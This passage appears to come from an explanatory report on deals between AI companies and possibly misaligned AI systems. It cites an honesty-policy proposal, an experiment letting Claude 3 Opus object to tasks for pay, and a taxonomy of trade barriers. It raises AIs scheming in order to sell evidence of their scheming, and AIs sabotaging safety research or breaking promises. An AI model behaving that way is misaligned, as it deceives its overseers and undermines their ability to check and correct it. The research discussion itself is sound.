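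Forethought has also drafted a company honesty policy, *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, to make real offers easier to believe. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the policy's supporters want companies to mark genuine offers with a credible "honest" tag and to compensate AIs that they deceive in safety tests. That would make many existing tests harder to run.

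It is also unclear what, if anything, AIs want. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked, sometimes with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It took the offer more than 75% of the time. But the money changed its behavior no more than the chance to raise its objection with Fish, who works on model welfare. Being able to object may therefore have mattered more than being paid. Transformer also warns that paying AIs for evidence of their own scheming could encourage them to scheme so they can sell the evidence.

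*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that a company may not have the authority to promise what an AI wants, especially a share of the distant future. It favors deals that both sides can complete soon, such as immediate payment for evidence that people can check at once. This makes the company's promise easier to believe, but it gives up the main advantage of deferral, which is having time to find out whether the AI kept its word. If the AI promises not to sabotage safety research, for example, finding out may take years.
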